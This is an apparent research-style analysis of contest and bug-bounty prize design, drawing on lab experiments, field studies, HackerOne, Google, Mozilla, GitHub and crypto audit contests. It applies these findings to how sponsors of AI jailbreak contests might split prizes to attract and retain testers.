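In most contest experiments, subjects spend more than the theory predicts. Judging from their average earnings, the students spent about 30 francs per round on effort in the small-luck lottery, compared with a prediction of 12, and about 23 with the shared prize. But in the contest that the better performer won outright, they spent less than predicted when luck was small. Cason and colleagues found this surprising because earlier experiments with similar contests, including one by Harbring and Irlenbusch in 2003, had usually found effort at or above the prediction.

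One cause is that people like to win. After the main contests, Cason and colleagues ran another with no prize. About 58 per cent of the students still paid for a chance to be told they had won. Those who spent the most in this contest had also chosen about nine more units of effort than other students in the contests for money. Students who avoided risk chose less effort in all three contests, while a dislike of unequal pay made no measurable difference.

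Mistakes are another cause of overspending, though whether they raise or lower spending depends on how much play money the experimenter provides. People choosing at random would spend an average of 30 francs from an allowance of 60 and 20 francs from an allowance of 40, compared with the 22.5 predicted for Sheremeta's single-prize contest. Actual spending averaged 30.0 francs with the larger allowance and 21.6 with the smaller one. Only 12 students had the smaller allowance, but the result suggests that some of the overspending comes from the laboratory setup. Testers use their own time rather than an allowance from a sponsor, so they may be more careful with it.

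Experience reduces overspending only a little. In Sheremeta's contests, spending fell by an estimated average of about 3.4 francs between the first round and the fifth, and by less than one more franc by the thirtieth. In the later experiment by Cason and colleagues, effort showed no reliable decline over 20 rounds in the lottery and shared-prize contests, and it rose with experience when the better performer won everything. Sheremeta also studied contests with an elimination stage before the final, where experience reduced overspending in the first stage but not in the final. The two stages together drew more effort than an equivalent single contest, contrary to the theory.

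Charging people to enter a contest doesn't stop them from overspending. *Contests with entry fees* reports that too many subjects entered when fees were higher, and that those who entered bid more than predicted at every fee. Contests may therefore attract more work than their prizes justify, but a recurring contest can rely on that extra work only while testers are willing to keep putting in more than they get back.

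### Why the laboratory says little about return

The prize split that gets the most effort also tends to leave contestants with the least. In Sheremeta's experiment, subjects competing for one prize together spent as much as it was worth, so they gained nothing on average. With two equal prizes, they gained 8.4 francs per round. In the contests run by Cason and colleagues where luck played a small part, students gained an average of 6.7 francs when the better performer won the whole prize and 27.1 francs when they shared it. People outside the laboratory can stop entering contests if they gain nothing, but these subjects stayed for the next round because the session wasn't over.

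Subjects could spend zero, and some of Sheremeta's did so in every round. But spending zero is a poor proxy for leaving a contest, because a student can sit out a round without losing anything and start again a minute later. A tester who leaves finds other work, loses touch with the other testers and has to learn about a new model before returning.

Losing is also less painful in the laboratory. Freeman and Gelber paid every subject a $13 show-up fee. Even someone who won nothing in the single-prize tournament took home about $15, including the fee and the maze payments from the first round. The average across all subjects was $20.45. Someone who loses a single-prize jailbreak contest gets nothing for days or weeks of work. In the play-money experiments, subjects received cash for only a few randomly chosen rounds, so most individual losses cost them no money.

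The closest evidence on how people respond to a result is how their spending changes from one round to the next. Sheremeta's subjects spent about two francs more after a win than after a loss. The increase came from winners who had spent more than their group's average. Winners who had spent less than the average cut their spending in the next round, perhaps because they knew they had been lucky. Subjects faced different rivals each time and had learned nothing new about their own ability, so a rational player would have ignored the previous result. Testers might react similarly to a lucky find, but a reaction within a minute is weak evidence about whether someone will return after three months.

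An experiment on retention would have to let subjects choose whether to return. The experimenter could assign prize splits at random in a first session, invite everyone to a second one several weeks later and count who came. Such an experiment would need far more subjects than most of these studies had. In the hypothetical example from the theory of repeated rounds, about 40 per cent of testers returned after a contest with forty prizes and 30 per cent after a contest with one. An experiment would need roughly 350 people under each split to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size, and more if testers in the same contest influenced one another's decisions.

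## Field studies of coding, design and innovation contests

People who sign up for a real contest can leave at any time. Many submit nothing, and many who do submit never enter another contest. Field studies record these choices, which laboratory sessions mostly rule out. But field studies are harder to interpret because sponsors usually set prizes to suit the task, so the most useful ones are the few in which researchers assigned prizes at random.

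### One prize or ten in a software contest

*The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2021) describes a software contest that the researchers ran in the Mexican state of Baja California with Thermo Fisher Scientific, a large biotechnology company. The company's non-management staff, employees of other local technology firms and students could compete alone or in teams. Of the 184 people who signed up, 93 entered alone and the rest formed 39 teams. They had 54 hours over a weekend to design software that would give small clinics and laboratories access to expensive medical equipment.

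The organisers randomly put half of these competitors in a winner-take-all contest for $15,000, about 79 per cent of a Mexican software developer's annual income. The other half competed for the same total, split among the top ten. The top four places paid $6,000, $3,000, $1,500 and $900, and the next six paid $600 each. Competitors faced only others in their own half, and the judges didn't know which prizes each competitor was competing for.

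| | One prize | Ten prizes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Competitors (teams or individuals) | 66 | 66 |
| Submitted a project | 22 | 20 |
| Average rank for novelty (higher is better) | 3.21 | 2.61 |
| Average overall rank (higher is better) | 2.74 | 2.43 |

The two splits produced almost the same number of projects, but there were too few competitors to rule out that the single prize lowered the submission rate by 13 percentage points or raised it by 19.

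The difference in novelty is clearer, and chance alone would produce one this large only about four times in a hundred. Graff Zivin and Lyons attribute it to risk-taking, since a safe, second-best project earned nothing in the winner-take-all contest. In the contest with ten prizes, only 20 projects ended up competing, so an average one was nearly good enough to win $600. The judges' scores did not differ reliably on the other four criteria, which included how well the software worked and how easy it was to use.

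This somewhat supports offering a single prize for finding a universal jailbreak, since familiar methods have probably failed already. But the judges could reward an original prototype that barely worked, while even an original jailbreak must work to earn anything.

Teams and individuals seemed to respond differently. Fourteen of 20 teams submitted a project for the single prize, compared with nine of 19 on the ladder. Among solo entrants, eight of about 46 submitted for the single prize and 11 of about 46 on the ladder. Graff Zivin and Lyons conclude that winner-take-all increased output among teams, but a gap this large between the two groups of teams would arise by chance about one time in six. Teams also produced a larger share of the single-prize projects and tended to score higher for novelty, but this accounts for only about 0.04 of the 0.60 difference in novelty shown in the table.

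The results for subgroups of competitors are fragile because the contest attracted only about half as many people as planned. In the 2020 working paper, Graff Zivin and Lyons reported that the winner-take-all prize made projects more novel mainly among people relatively willing to take risks. In the published version, they report no evidence that such people did better under winner-take-all.

The experiment also can't show which split attracts more entrants, because everyone signed up knowing the total prize money but not how the organisers would divide it. In a survey before the results came out, most people in both groups said they preferred several prizes, as did the eventual winner of the $15,000. That preference had no visible effect on whether people finished a project, but it might have affected whether they signed up if they had known the split in advance.

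*The Creativity Contest* (2021) studies contests that ask employees to share ideas at work. It predicts that several small prizes will raise participation when judging is subjective, because an idea then only has to reach the evaluator's top group. That prediction seems to have failed, since a summary of the research, *How Can Contests Motivate Creativity*, reports that replacing one large prize with several small ones did not increase participation overall. Employees did submit more ideas when a colleague judged them instead of a manager, because they felt they knew better what a colleague would like. The sponsor of an AI contest might similarly attract more testers by clarifying what counts as a break than by dividing the money differently.

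### Sales contests with five winners

In *Designing Sales Contests*, Lim, Ahearne and Ham (2009) also report two field experiments with results favouring several prizes over one. They randomly divided 60 young salespeople raising money for an American university into four groups of 15. Each group had $300 in prizes and six weeks to sell sponsorships and places in a golf tournament. In two groups the top seller won all $300, and in the other two the top five won $60 each.

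Average sales were $897 per person with one winner and $1,391 with five, or 55 per cent more. In the second experiment, the same people asked companies for donations. They raised an average of $358 per person when there were five equal prizes of $40, and $333 when there were six prizes decreasing from $70 to $7, which is no real difference.

The researchers had chosen five winners because of a model by Kalra and Shi (2001), in which contestants are equally able but dislike risk. A contestant's satisfaction with a prize rises in proportion to the prize raised to the power α, where a lower α means a stronger dislike of risk. With *N* contestants, the most productive number of equal prizes is about

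*N* × (1 − α) / (2 − α).

If contestants are indifferent to risk, α is 1 and the formula gives zero prizes, which in practice means one. As α falls towards zero, the number of prizes rises towards half the number of contestants. The salespeople's choices between lotteries implied an α of about 0.5, which gives five prizes for 15 people. Luck in this model has a rising hazard rate, and Drugov and Ryvkin recommend a single prize in that case if people are indifferent to risk, so the extra prizes are due entirely to people's dislike of risk.

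The model also explains why the ladder did no better than equal prizes. For 15 contestants with an α of 0.5, it predicts that one prize draws only 59 per cent as much effort as the best ladder, while five equal prizes draw 94.5 per cent as much. An experiment with 60 people had little chance of detecting the small gap between equal prizes and the ladder. A sponsor who thinks testers dislike risk therefore has much more to gain from choosing roughly the right number of prizes than from working out how steeply their values should decline.

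There are two reasons to doubt the 55 per cent figure. First, only two groups worked under each prize split. One very strong seller could have discouraged a whole group, but the statistical tests treat the members as 30 independent people. Second, the two experiments overlapped for four weeks, so some of the lost work may have moved to the other contest, where people who gave up on the $300 prize could collect donations instead. Testers who can choose between several AI contests can switch in the same way.

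The sales and software results conflict less than they seem to. Lim and his colleagues measured how much people sold, in a job where more calls tend to bring in more money, while Graff Zivin and Lyons found their clearest effect on the novelty of the work. A contest scored by the number of breaks across many models is more like selling sponsorships, and searching for a universal jailbreak is more like inventing a product. The prizes also differed in size. A prize of $300 for six weeks' work may be too small to keep an average salesperson trying for first place, while $15,000 for a weekend is enough to attract people with a small chance of winning.

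Effort depends on the number of contestants as well as the prizes. Casas-Arce and Martinez-Jerez (2009) studied sales contests among retailers and found that effort rose when contests were introduced, mostly effort to reach more customers, but the increase was smaller when more retailers took part. A sponsor whose contest grows from round to round may therefore need to add prizes just to keep each tester's incentive the same.

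### Larger prizes on Taskcn

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions*, varied the size of a single prize instead of dividing it. In June 2009 they posted 120 translation jobs and 28 small programming jobs on Taskcn, a Chinese website where clients usually pay only for the best submission. They randomly set the prize for each job at 100 or 300 yuan, then worth about $15 and $44. The larger prize attracted significantly more submissions, and better ones. Experienced users were more likely than beginners to choose the better-paid jobs.

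Liu and colleagues describe an earlier study of the same website, by Yang and co-authors in 2008, which found only a weak correlation between the prize and the number of submissions. People rated the skill needed for 157 of the tasks, and clients had offered larger prizes for the harder ones. The difficulty probably kept away some of the people whom the money would have attracted.

Records of AI contests can be misleading in the same way. OpenAI doubled its reward for biological jailbreaks after models had become harder to break. If the number of testers then stayed the same, the larger reward might still have attracted some who would not have taken part without it.

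Even when larger prizes attract more people, the returns may diminish quickly. In *Crowdsourcing and All-Pay Auctions*, DiPalantino and Vojnovic (2009) model people choosing among contests and find that participation rises roughly with the logarithm of the prize, so raising a prize from $10,000 to $20,000 adds about as many entrants as raising it from $1,000 to $2,000. The model fitted Taskcn's records better when the researchers included only more experienced users.

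Every job in the Taskcn experiment had one winner, so the experiment can't test Ghosh and Kleinberg's prediction that splitting a large fund attracts many more people. It does show that comparisons of prize splits have to hold the total fund constant. Otherwise, a contest with twenty prizes and a larger budget might attract more people simply because it pays more.

### Strong rivals

In two-thirds of the translation jobs, Liu and colleagues posed as an ordinary user and submitted an excellent translation early. Other users could read it before deciding whether to compete. Strong translators were significantly less likely to enter these jobs, and the average quality of the later submissions fell. The researchers' theory had suggested that a high standard would mainly keep out people of low ability.

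The strong translators may have had better options. Users could choose from dozens or hundreds of open jobs, and a skilled translator could tell that the early submission would be hard to beat. A weak translator could paste the text into translation software and submit the result with almost no effort, whatever the chance of winning.

A leaderboard that shows one tester far ahead could therefore drive away the other strong testers first, at least if only the winner earns anything. But the translators already knew their task was possible, so the early submission could only lower their hopes of winning. In a jailbreak hunt, a rival's success also proves that a flaw exists, and in Halac and colleagues' model this can attract testers if the prize is shared.

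A public list of entrants can discourage others from entering. TopCoder, an American platform for programming contests, keeps submissions secret but rates each programmer's skill. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2010 study by Archak found that highly rated programmers tended to register early, which deterred others from entering. A sponsor that publishes names before the deadline may therefore lose testers, even if it hides the scores.

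Whether a sponsor should worry about losing them depends on the task. In another study of TopCoder that Liu and colleagues describe, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) found that as the number of competitors grew, solutions got worse for easier tasks and better for challenging ones. If nobody knows the best approach, extra competitors can try different ones, which may make up for each competitor putting in less effort.

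New approaches sometimes come from unexpected people. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010) studied 166 scientific problems on InnoCentive, a platform where companies post research questions that their own scientists have usually failed to answer. They found that being on the margins of a technical field or its social circles helped explain who succeeded. Hunting for a jailbreak on a well-defended model is more like solving these problems than doing routine translation, so attracting a wide range of testers is probably worthwhile even if each one works a little less as a result.

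The type of contest also affects who enters. In a field experiment on TopCoder, Boudreau and Lakhani (2012) found that letting people sort themselves by their taste for competition made a significant difference. Liu and colleagues report that this was likely because people who enjoyed competing worked harder, not because of hidden differences in skill. If a winner-take-all contest gets more hours per tester than a shared pool, part of the difference may therefore come from who chose to enter, and moving the pool's testers into the winner-take-all contest wouldn't necessarily make them work as hard as those who chose it.

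### Who enters the next contest

Most people on these platforms have never won anything. On Taskcn, about 243,000 of the 2.9 million registered users (8.5 per cent) had won at least one reward by August 2010. A platform that relies on regular participants therefore needs people to keep competing after they lose, or has to replace those who leave.

Hofstetter, Zhang and Herrmann, in *Successive Open Innovation Contests and Incentives*, studied more than 260 contests and 6,000 participants on Atizo, a website where companies ask the public for ideas. People tended to stop entering after a while, which made the crowd much smaller, but those who had received a reward were less likely to stop.

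Records like these can't show that the reward kept people coming back, because winners differ from losers before anyone is paid. That difference alone can produce a large gap in return rates. Suppose winning has no effect on whether a tester returns, and 50 of 200 testers are skilled and keen. Each of these 50 has a 40 per cent chance of winning a prize and a 70 per cent chance of returning. Each of the other 150 has a 4 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of returning. On average, 58 per cent of the winners return, compared with 29 per cent of the losers.

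A sponsor that pays prizes to many ranks could make a fairer comparison between testers just above and just below the last paid place. If a contest pays 40 people, those who finish fortieth and forty-first are probably similar in skill and interest. One contest would provide too few such pairs, but the sponsor could combine results from many rounds. However, the comparison would only measure the effect of winning a small prize rather than narrowly missing one, and finishing forty-first may feel different from finishing last.

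Hofstetter and colleagues avoided the problem by also running an online experiment. They invited people to two successive idea contests, randomly assigning half to winner-take-all contests and half to contests that split the same total prize money among the top 20. In the first contest, the winner-take-all group produced significantly better ideas. But only 37 per cent of that group entered the second contest, compared with 50 per cent of the 20-prize group. In the second contest, the 20-prize group produced the better ideas.

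Because the researchers assigned the prizes at random, differences in skill or interest probably don't explain the gap in return rates. If an AI contest with 200 testers had the same rates, 100 would return under the shared prizes and 74 under the single prize, so the single-prize contest would need 26 more newcomers to keep the field as large. If the rates held for another round and nobody new joined, the numbers would fall to 50 and about 27.

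The reason more people returned is less clear. Hofstetter and colleagues argue that people take a reward as a sign that they are good at the task, which makes them more interested in doing it again. In line with this, people who had received nothing in the first contest put less effort into the second and produced fewer ideas. But this compares winners with losers, so differences in ability could explain some of the gap.

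Each group also appears to have faced the same kind of prizes both times. People may have returned to the contest with 20 prizes because they had won something, or because they liked their chances of winning next time. The reason matters if a sponsor wants to pay many testers in the first round and then switch to a single large prize, but not if the prize structure will stay the same. The first explanation suggests that testers would still return after the switch, and the second suggests that many would not.

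If a reward works mainly because people take it as a sign that they are good at the task, a sponsor might get some of the benefit without paying more people. It could tell testers privately which of their methods came close, or give certificates to those who just missed a prize. Hofstetter and colleagues recommend more positive feedback, but their comparison of prize structures doesn't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of money.

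The experiment also shows how a sponsor could draw the wrong conclusion from a single trial contest. The single prize looked better after the first contest, and its drawback appeared only in the second. Graff Zivin and Lyons stopped after one weekend, so their result for novelty could also have faded or reversed if they had invited everyone back.

Hofstetter and colleagues conclude that offering more prizes brings back more of the strongest participants and improves both the best and the average ideas in later contests. That would help even a sponsor who wants only a universal jailbreak. But the judges of an idea contest can always rank the entries and pay 20 people, while a sponsor seeking a jailbreak might have to reward partial progress to pay that many.

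## Records of software bug bounties

Some companies have run software bug bounties for more than a decade, so these programmes provide a longer record of how testers behave. The record shows what testers do when rewards rise, easy flaws run out or another programme opens. It can't show directly whether one prize works better than twenty, because most programmes pay per finding and have no closing date, rather than dividing a fixed fund among ranked testers.

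### Graded and flat rewards

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, compared three years of payments for flaws in the Chrome and Firefox web browsers. Google's Chrome programme paid little on average but offered a few large rewards, while Mozilla's Firefox programme paid a fixed sum.

| | Chrome (graded) | Firefox (flat) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total paid | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
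| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average bounty | about $1,160 | about $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws in security advisories that came from the programme | 28% | 24% |

Google got more than two and a half times as many findings as Mozilla for almost the same money, perhaps partly because a graded scale pays less for minor flaws. Firefox also had far more critical flaws, which Finifter and colleagues attribute to the way it was built, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two scales. It does show that a programme can attract hundreds of reports with small typical payments and a chance of a large one.

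Neither programme's reward scale produced many repeat winners. Testers who had earned anything had most often earned only one reward. Some may have kept searching without success, so these counts don't show how many left. The work typically paid less than a full-time job, so most testers could not have lived on it. The low pay also made the programmes cheap. SecurityWeek, citing the same study, reported that bounties could be two to hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring experts.

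Mozilla's payments later varied more. It paid nearly $1 million for about 350 flaws between 2017 and 2019, according to SecurityWeek's *Mozilla Offers Bigger Rewards for Firefox Vulnerabilities*. The average payment was about $2,700, but the most common was $4,000.

### Why testers move on

A tester who has found several flaws in one product has usually used up their best ideas for it. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) measured this effect in 35 public programmes on the bounty platform HackerOne. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then declined in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. By that formula, the rate falls to 40 per cent of its first-week level after ten weeks and to about 21 per cent after a year.

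Maillart and colleagues calculate how a tester's expected payoff varies with *k*, the number of flaws the tester has found in one programme. Total earnings rise in proportion to *k*^1.40, because later flaws pay more. The frequency with which testers reach *k* flaws falls in proportion to *k*^−1.85. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff proportional to *k*^−0.45.

A tester who finds ten flaws therefore earns about 25 times as much as one who finds a single flaw, but testers reach ten only about one seventieth as often, so the expected payoff is nearly two-thirds lower. When Maillart and colleagues count a tester's findings across all programmes, the expected payoff instead rises with *k* and is about 55 per cent higher at ten flaws than at one, so testers gain by moving between programmes.

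To offset the decline within a single programme, a sponsor would have to pay about 71 times the first reward for ten flaws. The top loyalty bonus in OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty adds only about 15 per cent. But Maillart and colleagues' frequencies include testers who stopped because they found a job or lost interest, so these figures may overstate how quickly flaws become harder to find.

New programmes also seem to draw testers away from old ones. In the simplest of four statistical models, each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports at each existing programme. Maillart and colleagues had expected older programmes to lose the most, but they lost less in the models that tested this.

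One recommendation is to spend money on recruiting new testers rather than on keeping those who have already done well. Programmes with twice as many testers had about 2.1 times as many findings. This may be because each newcomer brings different methods or, more simply, because software with many flaws attracts many testers. For AI contests, the advice depends on how much the target changes. If old methods fail on a new model, each round resembles a new programme, and experienced testers have new flaws to look for.

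### How much a higher price buys

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, used private records from HackerOne, where Ng worked, covering more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020. They estimated how the number of valid reports a programme received each month varied with its average bounty, its age, its industry, how quickly it resolved reports and how many new programmes opened.

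One study found that at the median programme, which received four valid reports a month, a 1 per cent higher bounty went with only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent more valid reports. Economists call this ratio the price elasticity of supply. Suppose a programme pays $500 each for 100 reports and the elasticity is 0.2. Doubling the bounty brings in about 15 more reports and raises the bill from $50,000 to $115,000, so each extra report costs about $4,400.

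Sridhar and Ng conclude that testers are largely motivated by things other than money, such as experience, reputation or altruism, but the estimate can't establish that. A tester who cares a lot about money may still find no more flaws when the bounty is higher, because few flaws are left or because the tester has no spare time. Sridhar and Ng also lacked data on how serious each flaw was, and think they probably underestimated the response to higher bounties as a result. They used statistical techniques to isolate the causal effects of new programmes and response times, but not of the bounty itself.

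Sridhar and Ng agree with Maillart and colleagues that programmes receive fewer reports as they age. Programmes older than three-quarters of the sample received about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than those younger than three-quarters of it. Sridhar and Ng found no statistically significant loss of reports when rival programmes opened, which seems to conflict with Maillart and colleagues, but the estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with a loss of 0.2 reports a month for each new programme, and at that rate ten launches in a month would halve the median programme's reports.

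### Google's larger rewards

Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) were better able to study the effect of reward size in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, because in July 2024 Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 but left rewards for the least sensitive unchanged. Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, examined 957 flaws that 487 testers reported in 2023 and 2024.

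The number of flaws rose by about 13 a month, or 37 per cent. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, since the number also rose by 11 per cent in two other Google programmes that kept their published rewards the same. A test for a sudden jump in July 2024 also estimated a rise of 13 a month, but its margin of error included a small fall. Wang and colleagues put the overall elasticity at about 0.2, at the top of Sridhar and Ng's range.

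The most valuable findings increased far more. Flaws found in the most sensitive systems rose from one every three months to more than three a month, and reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 a month to 5.7. The first increase is based on only about six flaws before the change and 20 after it, so its exact size is very uncertain, but a rise that large would be hard to explain by chance.

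Google attracted a small group of unusually productive newcomers, and existing testers moved towards the more valuable targets. The number of newcomers per month did not increase significantly, and the vast majority of them never found a flaw that Google accepted. A sponsor that judged the change by the number of first-time submitters would have missed most of its effect.

The Google data are good evidence for raising the rewards for serious findings, but not for winner-take-all, because every tester who found a serious flaw could earn the higher reward regardless of rank. Google's monthly payments for flaws in the most sensitive systems also rose from about $2,500 to about $55,000, estimated by multiplying the number of findings by the average payment. A sponsor with a fixed fund would have to take the extra money from the rewards for lesser findings, and the Google data can't show how many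 testers would leave as a result.

Some of the new talent probably came from rival programmes, because Google's was the only large one that raised its rewards in that period. If every AI developer raised its top reward at once, each might gain less. Testers must also believe that extra work will produce something. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Ho and colleagues (2015) on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which higher bonuses worked if people thought that effort would improve their results. Testers may not believe this when a model is well defended.

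### What testers want besides a higher price

Rewards were among bug hunters' most important motivations in a survey by Akgul and co-authors (2023), as summarised by Wang and colleagues. However, the vast majority of bug hunters work part time, 27 per cent are full-time students, and the median bounty is $800, according to HackerOne figures that Sridhar and Ng cite.

Programme managers at HackerOne told Sridhar and Ng that beginners care least about how much a bounty pays, because they want experience and exposure, while the best testers care more because they have other options. This matches what happened at Google. It also suggests that small payments can be enough to attract beginners but not to keep them once they are skilled. HackerOne's chief executive, Mårten Mickos, was less worried about poorer companies, since testers take two or three years to build a strong reputation and can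 work for such companies in the meantime.

Sridhar and Ng describe another way Google keeps established testers, which is to pay them a retainer for taking part regularly, with bonuses for what they find. Jack Cable, a leading tester on HackerOne, said that this appealed to him. Unlike the five payment types, a retainer pays testers for time spent searching even when they find nothing, so it suits a sponsor who wants reassurance that a safeguard holds. It works only if the sponsor can tell whether testers are really searching.

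Legal risk can matter as much as pay. In a survey of 1,698 top HackerOne testers, nearly a quarter had kept a flaw to themselves because the company had no policy protecting them from legal action. But a sample of top testers leaves out nearly everyone who has quit, so it gives little evidence about why people leave.

Testers also risk working for nothing on duplicate reports, because most programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw. Slow fixes raise this risk, since other testers can keep finding a flaw until the company fixes it. The median programme in Sridhar and Ng's data took 52 days to resolve a report. They found no reliable relationship between resolution time and the number of reports a programme received, though they had expected slower programmes to receive fewer.

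According to *Mozilla Offers Bigger Rewards for Firefox Vulnerabilities*, Mozilla now splits a bounty among everyone who reports the same flaw within 72 hours of the first report. This reduces the risk of getting nothing because someone else reported the flaw first. If two testers report a $4,000 flaw a few hours apart, each gets $2,000 instead of one getting the full amount. Mozilla pays the same total, and testers who dislike risk are better off. They also have less reason to rush out a poor report, although anyone who reports the flaw after the 72 hours still gets nothing.

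### Crypto audit contests

Audit contests for cryptocurrency software are the closest software equivalent of a recurring AI contest with a shared prize pool. They cover smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. A project funds the pool, testers examine its code for a limited time, and judges decide which reports are valid.

Code4rena, one of the main platforms, has hosted more than 450 such audits, according to *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026). *Understanding Inconsistent State Update Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts* (2025) collected reports from 352 of its contests between April 2021 and October 2024, each lasting three to seven days. These contests averaged about eight a month, so a tester who did badly in one could enter another on different code within days.

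Organisers need a rule for dividing the prize money when several people find the same flaw. A simple rule gives each flaw a fixed number of points, splits them equally among its finders, and divides the fund in proportion to points. Suppose a contest has a $12,000 fund, and testers find one serious flaw worth ten points and one moderate flaw worth two. Each point is then worth $1,000. If tester A finds both flaws and B, C and D find only the moderate one, A receives $10,500 and the others receive $500 each.

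| | A | B, C and D | Newcomers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original four testers | $10,500 | $500 each | – |
| Four newcomers also find the moderate flaw | $10,250 | $250 each | $250 each |
| One newcomer finds both flaws | $5,400 | $400 each | $5,400 |

Splitting the prize for each flaw equally among the testers who report it rewards them for looking where others don't. A tester who finds a flaw alone earns ten times as much as one who shares it with nine others. In a pool that pays the same for every accepted report, by contrast, ten copies of one finding earn as much as ten different findings. Splitting also pays the first reporter no more than later ones, so testers can check their work until the deadline.

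When a flaw's points are split equally among everyone who reports it, a tester can gain by reporting it from two accounts. A second account adds nothing for someone who found the flaw alone, but if one rival also found it, the cheat's share rises from half to two-thirds. An organiser could cut a flaw's remaining points by, say, a tenth for each extra report, so that a lone finder would lose points by using a second account. With one rival, however, the cheat would still get 5.4 points instead of 4.5 for a ten-point flaw, so the organiser would also have to check identities.

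Prize funds and earnings vary widely. The platform Sherlock ran a four-week contest with a $2 million fund on software for Fusaka, an upgrade to the Ethereum blockchain. According to *SPECA* (2026), the contest drew 366 submissions and produced 101 valid issues. Only 15 were of at least low severity, according to *Beyond Code Reasoning* (2026), partly because a flaw had to affect more than 5 per cent of the network to count as even medium.

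At the other extreme, *Shuttle* (2026) describes a contest that ended in November 2026, in which 896 testers competed for a $50,000 fund. The average share was about $56. An AI-based workflow came third and earned $1,136, or 2.3 per cent of the fund. Its 34 scored findings received only 7.24 points, about 0.2 each, presumably because many other testers had reported most of the same findings. A person who spent 40 hours reaching third place would have made about $28 an hour, and almost everyone else would have made less.

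Under the lottery model of entry, a $50,000 fund would support about 100 equally able testers who cared only about money, even if taking part cost each of them just $5. Nearly nine times as many people submitted something to this contest. They may have overestimated their chances, wanted the practice or put in very little work, and each explanation has different consequences for the next contest. Studies of these platforms mostly examine the flaws rather than the people who report them, so they don't show how many entrants return after winning nothing.

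### AI-written reports

Judges accepted 78 of the 84 reports from the AI entry in that contest, which found six of the eight most serious flaws. *Shuttle* puts the average cost of using the AI models at about $5 per project in its tests, excluding the cost of developing the workflow and of filtering and verifying its reports. Good AI-assisted testers therefore reduce everyone else's share of the pool, whereas careless ones use up the sponsor's time.

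Public programmes had trouble with invalid reports long before AI could write them. Sridhar and Ng note that public programmes on HackerOne engage 3.5 times as many testers as private, invitation-only ones, but receive roughly ten times as many invalid reports. Language models made this problem worse by letting people produce plausible reports without understanding the software.

In May 2026, GitHub tightened its standards and began paying for some reports in branded merchandise instead of cash, according to *GitHub will start paying some bug bounty hunters in swag* (2026). Two months later, GitHub (2026) announced separate pay scales for the public and for a permanent invitation-only group.

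| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), GitHub's new public rates are at most half the old ones at every level; a critical flaw previously earned $20,000 to more than $30,000. The new rates are also fixed sums. GitHub says the old ranges left testers uncertain and made work for its staff.

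Testers qualify for the higher scale with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. GitHub (2023) described an earlier version of the private programme, whose criteria included earnings of at least $20,000. At the new public rates, a tester can qualify after earning $10,000 from one critical flaw, or only $1,750 from seven low-severity ones. Each later high-severity finding is worth an extra $15,000, more than any standard public reward. The small public payments serve partly as a trial period, and the main reward for doing well is higher pay for later findings.

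If Sridhar and Ng's elasticity applies, halving public rewards would reduce the number of valid public reports GitHub receives by only 7 to 13 per cent. The best testers would probably react more strongly to the cut, but they can move to the private scale. The risk is that capable people who are still one or two findings short of qualifying for that scale will work on another company's bounties instead.

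GitHub also limits people without a good enough record on HackerOne to four initial reports. Suppose a capable newcomer has a 30 per cent chance of acceptance with each report, and a careless one has a 2 per cent chance. The capable newcomer has a 76 per cent chance of getting at least one of the four accepted, compared with 8 per cent for the careless one. The limit screens people well, but about a quarter of capable newcomers would use all four reports without having one accepted.

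Other sponsors have narrowed what they pay for or rewarded better reports. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) describes changes meant to steer testers towards novel research and away from results that open-source tools or Mozilla's own checks already produce. This removes payment for the work that is easiest to automate. OpenAI, by contrast, has raised its payments.

In 2025 OpenAI increased the maximum reward in its Security Bug Bounty from $20,000 to $100,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. Bonuses it added in November 2026 raised the maximum to about $172,000. Pogorelec reports that ordinary rewards rose too. For findings of medium severity or above, the middle of the pay range is now, on average, over four times as high as before, which may matter more to most testers than the higher maximum. OpenAI also promised to top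 up bounties from the previous 30 days, so recent finders did not lose money by reporting before the increase.

With an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, a fourfold increase in rewards would bring in 15 to 32 per cent more valid reports. Google's experience suggests the gain could be much larger for serious flaws. OpenAI's bonus for report quality may also help with weak submissions, because a convincing demonstration of a flaw is harder to fake than a description.

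### When reports cost almost nothing

The case for many small payments is weaker when reports are easy to produce, though perhaps not by as much as it first seems. Suppose a report takes $50 worth of a tester's time and earns $250 if accepted. Submitting is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is at least 20 per cent. If AI cuts the cost to $1, a chance of 0.4 per cent is enough. At that rate, the sponsor reads 250 reports for each one it accepts. If reading a report costs $20, the sponsor spends $5,000 on reviews for each $250 it pays out.

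Replacing the small payments with one large prize doesn't solve this problem. A $10,000 prize makes a report that costs $1 to produce worth sending even if its chance of winning is one in 10,000. The large prize may come with a clearer test, such as getting answers to every question on a fixed list, which software might be able to check at little expense. But the saving comes from the test, and a sponsor could use an equally clear test to award many small payments.

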